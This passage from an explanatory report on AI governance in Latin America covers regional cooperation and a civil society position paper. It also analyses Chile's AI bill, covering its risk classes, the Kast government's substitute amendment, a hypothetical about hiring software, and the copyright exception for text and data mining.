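Each country could fund its own strategy, so more money would not necessarily require more regional cooperation. Cooperation makes most sense where the cost is too high for one country or where countries have more influence together, and three of the region's problems fit that description. Large computers are expensive, and most countries would use only part of one. Text in the region's languages is more useful for training a model when countries pool it, which is the reasoning behind Latam-GPT. The 2025 edition of ILIA found that the region has less influence on global rules because it is poorly represented in the bodies that set technical standards. A shared delegation would help with that at little cost.

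Computing is the hardest of these to share. Because Brazil has nearly all of the region's computing capacity for AI, sharing would in the near term mostly mean Brazil letting its neighbours use its machines. Brazil would want something in return, but neither the first Roadmap nor the OECD's summary of the second specifies what. If governments can't agree on who pays and who gets access, they may keep commissioning studies because that is easier than sharing.

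Cooperation also takes officials' time, and the number of forums keeps growing. On 3 November 2026, Ibero-American governments launched a separate AI alliance in Madrid to promote responsible AI and their countries' digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from it. Both had signed the Santiago Declaration. For small governments, the alliance adds to the overlap between the summits and eLAC, although ministers in Montevideo had said they wanted to avoid duplicating efforts.

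### What civil society and academic groups asked for

The day before the Santo Domingo summit, civil society groups and academics met in the city. The programme, Globethics' *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026), lists three Dominican officials as welcome speakers, including the head of the government's technology office. Globethics, an international ethics organisation, then edited a position paper, drawing on contributions from 30 organisations through a survey, a webinar and the meeting. It submitted the paper to the United Nations for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

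The paper is friendlier to the summits than one might expect. Its authors count the three ministerial declarations among the region's strengths, and they address their recommendations to states and international organisations in general. But they ask for a good deal that ministers have not agreed to:

- **Money.** They want a regional innovation fund, shared high-performance computing for the countries with the least capacity, and contributions from the foreign companies that profit from the region's data and markets.
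- **Prohibitions.** They list seven kinds of AI that states should ban whoever operates them and for whatever purpose. Among them are lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and predictive policing based on profiling.
- **Participation.** They want the involvement of civil society and academia to be a binding condition of AI governance, with the power to request audits or independent reviews where risks are serious.
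- **Follow-up.** They propose a regional mechanism, led by civil society and academia in collaboration with states, that would publish verifiable indicators and report to the next ministerial summit.

The request for follow-up points to a weakness in the summits. Under the first Roadmap, the Working Group checks progress twice a year, so governments review their own performance. They also invite other groups to take part "under the leadership of national governments", which allows a government to ignore awkward advice. Public indicators would make it easier to tell which of the 11 products countries had finished.

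Getting foreign AI companies to contribute would be harder. A region with about 1% of the world's AI investment has little leverage over where those companies spend their money, but its more than 600 million potential customers would strengthen its position if governments negotiated together. This is probably the strongest practical argument for the common position ministers have been promising since 2023.

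CENIA is among the 18 organisations that endorsed the final version, but Durán is not among the individual signatories. The endorsement therefore commits the centre he manages to binding international rules and a list of prohibited uses, without showing that he personally supports every item. CENIA also has ties to the process that the paper seeks to change. Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards* describes a partnership in which the centre and UNESCO, which helps to run the summits, develop training and educational resources on AI.

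The paper has drawn little visible response from the summit's organisers. UNESCO emphasised in *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap*, published on 2 July 2026, that countries had agreed on concrete priorities and strengthened their cooperation. Burbano, discussing the summit a few days later, was not replying to the paper, but she too wanted to judge governments by the policies they put into practice. She did not propose that anyone outside government do the judging.

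## Chile's AI bill and national AI policy

Chile's Congress has been considering a bill to set binding rules for AI since April 2023. Six months later, ministers in Santiago agreed only to analyse whether the region needed such rules. Gabriel Boric's government wrote its own version of the bill in 2024, based on the European model. On 4 December 2026, José Antonio Kast's government filed a substitute amendment that would replace the whole text with less strict rules. Durán's most detailed public argument about Chilean law in 2026 was about copyright, which the government had put in a different bill.

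### The national policy and its 2024 update

Work on the policy began in 2019, when a Senate committee asked a group of experts to draw up a strategy. After two public consultations, the science ministry published the first National AI Policy in October 2021. The policy had no legal force, which the legislators behind the first AI bill complained about.

Boric's government updated the policy in 2024, adding an action plan with 177 initiatives across 14 ministries and making legislation an explicit goal. The policy's section on governance and ethics calls for a "comprehensive regulatory framework" for AI systems, which the bill is meant to provide, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), an analysis of the bill by two lawyers and a mathematician at the Catholic University of Chile. ILIA found in 2026 that the strategy has no budget.

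The updated policy has three parts: enabling factors, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. These are almost exactly the three dimensions of ILIA. The resemblance suggests that CENIA and the ministry divide up the subject in much the same way, though it doesn't by itself raise Chile's score.

Chile was also the first country to apply UNESCO's readiness assessment. It is unclear how much the assessment shaped the policy update. Amunátegui and colleagues list both among the steps that preceded the debate on the bill, but do not trace any change in the policy to UNESCO's findings. UNESCO's influence on the bill is clearer. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reports that the Boric government drew on principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD, as well as on European law.

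### How the bill reached the Senate

Members of Congress, not the government, proposed the first text. It went to a committee of the Chamber of Deputies on 26 April 2023. As of that July, the committee had not scheduled it for discussion, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's summary, *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023). The sponsors modelled the text on the draft EU AI Act and wanted a national AI commission to evaluate and authorise AI systems.

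The Boric government filed its own bill on 7 May 2024 with the backing of 11 ministries, and the Chamber merged the two. The Chamber heard more than 35 companies, public bodies, academics and other groups in 2023 and 2024, and the government proposed amendments on five occasions. The text shrank from more than 30 permanent articles to 18. Among other parts, deputies removed an advisory council on AI in which the government had wanted small firms to have a voice. CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the Chamber approved the merged bill and sent it to the Senate. The bill was in the Senate by December 2025.

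The Senate's committee on science and future challenges then waited for the new government's substitute amendment. When it had still not arrived by early November 2026, the committee voted without it. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reports that the committee unanimously approved the idea of legislating, set 4 December as a preliminary deadline for amendments and left the bill ready for the full Senate.

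In a vote on the idea of legislating, senators decide only whether there should be a law on the subject. They could vote yes whether they liked or disliked the European model, so the unanimous result is weak evidence of which text will pass. The government met the deadline, but as of 7 December no vote by the full Senate was known. Until senators adopt the amendment, the text before them is still the Chamber's, and any changes they make will have to go back to the deputies.

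### The risk classes and their duties

The Supreme Court's report to Congress, *Informe de proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Poder Judicial, 2024), gives the most detailed account of the Boric government's original bill. The court had to give its opinion because the bill affected the courts' powers. The bill's fines are in UTM, a Chilean accounting unit worth 72,802 pesos in December 2026.

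| Risk class | What belongs in it | Main duties | Maximum fine in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Subliminal manipulation, social scoring, real-time biometric identification in public places, and a few others | A ban, with some exceptions | 20,000 UTM (about US$1.4 million) |
| High | Systems with a significant risk of harming health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers | Risk management, data governance, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity | 10,000 UTM (about US$710,000) |
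| Limited | Systems that might mislead people who interact with them, without significant risk | Making clear to people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM (about US$350,000) |
| No evident risk | Everything else | None specific to the class | None specific to the class |

The data protection agency would investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and a company could challenge its decision in court. Anyone harmed by a system could also sue its operator for damages. Operators include the company that develops a system and the one that uses it.

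The Chamber kept the four classes and the maximum fine, but its text classifies *uses* of AI, whereas the 2024 text classified systems. The article, which Amunátegui and colleagues reproduce in full, defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, as well as selling it or putting it into service. This broad definition limits the concession to people who object to regulating technology as such, because a laboratory could have duties under the bill before anyone had used its product in the ordinary sense.

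### Kast's substitute amendment

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced the change of direction in August 2026. She called the Boric bill "incongruous" and objected that it followed European legislation in focusing on risk prevention and prohibitions. Ex-Ante's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she looked instead to the United States and Singapore, and wanted a law to encourage investment and innovation.

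By October the plan was a more flexible law with no risk categories. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), Lincolao wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", and warned that a country that only observes is a passenger. In Gómez's interview *Ximena Lincolao* (2026), she called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training as the main remedy.

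Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reports technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft from the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that handles the government's business in Congress. One dispute was over 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms, which would let them deduct the whole cost of an investment from their taxable profits at once instead of over several years. The treasury would therefore collect tax later.

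The amendment that the government eventually filed leaves tax incentives for further debate, so the finance ministry seems to have won at least a delay. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the main features:

- The amendment keeps the idea of a single framework law for AI, but its purpose is to enable the development, use and adoption of the technology.
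- Nobody needs prior authorisation.
- The rules focus heavily on the state.
- Penalties come from general laws and the laws of each sector, so the scale of AI fines disappears.

Lincolao said that the amendment "enshrines the freedom to innovate". It does not require prior authorisation, but this is only a limited change. The 2023 text provided for authorisation, but the science ministry under Boric maintained that the later bill did not. According to the ministry, that bill only required operators of high-risk systems to meet certain standards, and the authorities could check compliance afterwards. The amendment differs from the Chamber's text mainly in dropping the risk classes and the penalties attached to them.

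### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a Chilean company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The software learned from the chain's past hiring, and it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, many of whom are mothers.

Under the Boric government's approach, the first step is to classify the hiring software. It would almost certainly be high-risk, because employment is one of the areas with strict limits and greater duties, along with education, health and public order. If it also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, the 2024 text might have banned it altogether. For high-risk software, the developer would have to manage the risk of discrimination, check the training data, document how the software works and make sure it keeps records. A person would also have to be able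 to supervise it. The developer would not need permission before the first sale.

A rejected applicant could complain to the data protection agency, which could demand information and impose a fine. Under the 2024 scale, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be 10,000 UTM. The applicant could also sue, and the records would help her show why the software had marked her down.

Without risk classes, the same software would not be subject to these duties just because it is for hiring, and the company could sell it freely. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, presumably those on employment, discrimination and personal data. She might be better protected if the employer were a ministry instead of a supermarket, because the amendment focuses on the state.

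The discrimination could be equally illegal in both cases, but the likelihood of anyone finding it differs. Applicants usually see only a rejection and can't compare their scores with everyone else's. A law against discrimination does little to help people who have no reason to suspect it, which is the best argument for imposing duties in advance. The drawback is that every developer of hiring software has to do the paperwork, including those whose products treat applicants fairly.

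### Arguments over the risk classes

Amunátegui and colleagues make the fullest case against the bill's risk classes. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that a framework law for it makes no more sense than one for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot, for example, creates different legal risks in customer service than in surgery. In their view, regulators already understand fields such as banking and health, so another layer of rules would add costs and leave it unclear who is in charge.

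The chatbot example is a weak argument against this bill because the Chamber's text also classifies systems by how people use them. Their better argument, a familiar one, is that general-purpose models are hard to classify in advance.

The practical objections are the most serious. The data protection agency would receive broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. Experts consulted about the bill doubted that the agency would have enough trained staff, and some companies might avoid the rules by not declaring that they use AI. Chile is a small country with a small industry, and it has fewer resources for enforcement than the EU. If nobody enforced the bill's long lists of duties, they would mostly burden the companies that complied voluntarily.

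Amunátegui and colleagues propose replacing the classes with changes to each sector's laws and common technical standards for building models. The law would presume that a company certified under an international standard had taken due care, and courts would decide on compensation if its system caused harm. Before using any system that helps decide people's rights or benefits, public bodies would have to register and audit it. Much of this resembles Lincolao's amendment, which also focuses on the state and leaves penalties to other laws. But Amunátegui and colleagues oppose any general framework law, so they would not fully support her amendment.

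Critics worry about what protections would remain. Experts told Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, that the challenge is to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. A November opinion column in El Mostrador, *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), points out that Chile already has rules on administration, data and cybersecurity, but no common duty to evaluate and audit high-risk systems or to tell people when AI has influenced a public decision. Because the amendment focuses on the state, it might fill the gap in disclosure, but it would do less for someone turned down by a private employer or bank.

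Both sides also appeal to legal certainty. Under risk classes, a company knows its duties in advance if the definitions are clear, but critics told the Chamber that "high" and "unacceptable" risk were too broad. A flexible law imposes fewer duties at first but leaves more for regulators and judges to work out later. According to La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026), the government wants requirements to depend on where people use a system and what the consequences could be. That is sensible, but a company could find its duties harder to predict than if the law listed them.

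The claim about lost investment is harder to judge. Amunátegui and colleagues rely mainly on Europe, where critics say complicated rules have put companies at a disadvantage. Europe also differs from the United States in its capital markets and the size of its technology firms, so regulation can't be the only cause of its weaker position in AI. There is even less evidence for Chile, since neither version has been in force.

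### The exception for text and data mining

The copyright dispute began outside the AI bill, when the Kast government put a broad exception for text and data mining in Article 8 of its National Reconstruction Law, a large package of reforms. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reports that by early July 2026 the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, was promising a third version of the article, while doubts grew in the Senate's finance committee about whether it belonged in the package. In his column of 13 July, Durán also found it curious that the article was in the part of the law about raising revenue.

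He acknowledged that the media and creative industries had a "legitimate and urgent" concern. With a broad exception, developers could train models on almost anything they could lawfully read, and writers and publishers could lose the chance to sell their work for training. But he accused the media of behaving more like an interest group, and compared the industries to the logician Kurt Gödel, who starved because he feared being poisoned.

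Besides the claim about privacy, Durán made two arguments for the exception. First, he said that legal certainty, together with renewable energy and good connections, could bring data centres to Chile, especially for training models. He cited a figure of more than US$320 billion for global investment in computing infrastructure in 2025, which he said was more than Chile's GDP. Second, he argued that if models do not learn from Chilean texts, they will make more mistakes about Chile, and that the country could gradually disappear from them as developers train more on model-generated text.

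The cultural argument is the better one. A model can't represent a country if it was trained on little text about it, and CENIA ran into this problem when building Latam-GPT. But the argument supports giving developers access to Chilean texts, which a licensing scheme that pays publishers could also provide. If publishers earn less and so produce less, future models will have less new Chilean writing to learn from. The investment figure measures the size of the market, not how much of it a copyright exception would bring to Chile. Companies also consider electricity, land and permits when choosing sites.

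His point about privacy doesn't answer the publishers' objection, which is about money. Lawful access to an article does not settle whether a company may copy it to train a commercial product. The December amendment to the AI bill leaves the use of protected works for debate, so this dispute may well continue there.

### What Durán's view of danger implies for the bill

In the September 2026 La Tercera interview that Ferraro reported, Durán saw "a real risk" in AI in the wrong hands, not in the technology itself. The Chamber's text fits this view fairly well. It bans social scoring because of its effects on people, and the same statistical technique might be harmless in a weather forecast.

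Durán's remark is equally consistent with the case against the risk classes. Amunátegui and colleagues also start from the idea that technologies are not good or bad in themselves but depend on their use, and they conclude that Chile should abandon the classes. Someone who believes that danger comes from use could want the law to impose duties in advance on the most dangerous uses, or could want courts to punish misuse after it happens. The choice depends on how often harm goes unnoticed, how well regulators can predict it and how much compliance costs. Durán does not address these questions in his remark, so it is not evidence that he supports either approach.

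The hiring example also shows a limit of the remark. The supermarket may use the software carefully and in good faith and still discriminate because of the developer's choices about training data. "Irresponsible use" covers this only if "use" includes development, as it does in the Chamber's definition. Durán's own concerns also go beyond misuse. 24 Horas' *Rodrigo Durán (Cenia) "No hay ningún tipo de trabajo u ocupación* (2026) reports that in August he warned about the concentration of AI development in China and the United States, a problem that would remain even if every user behaved responsibly.

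Durán's remarks at the Santiago forum in 2023 suggest that he wants an AI law to rest on competent legislators and groundwork like Europe's. In 2024, Chile passed a framework law on cybersecurity and a new law on personal data. These laws remove one reason to delay an AI law, although the agency that the data law created would also have to enforce the Chamber's version of the AI bill.
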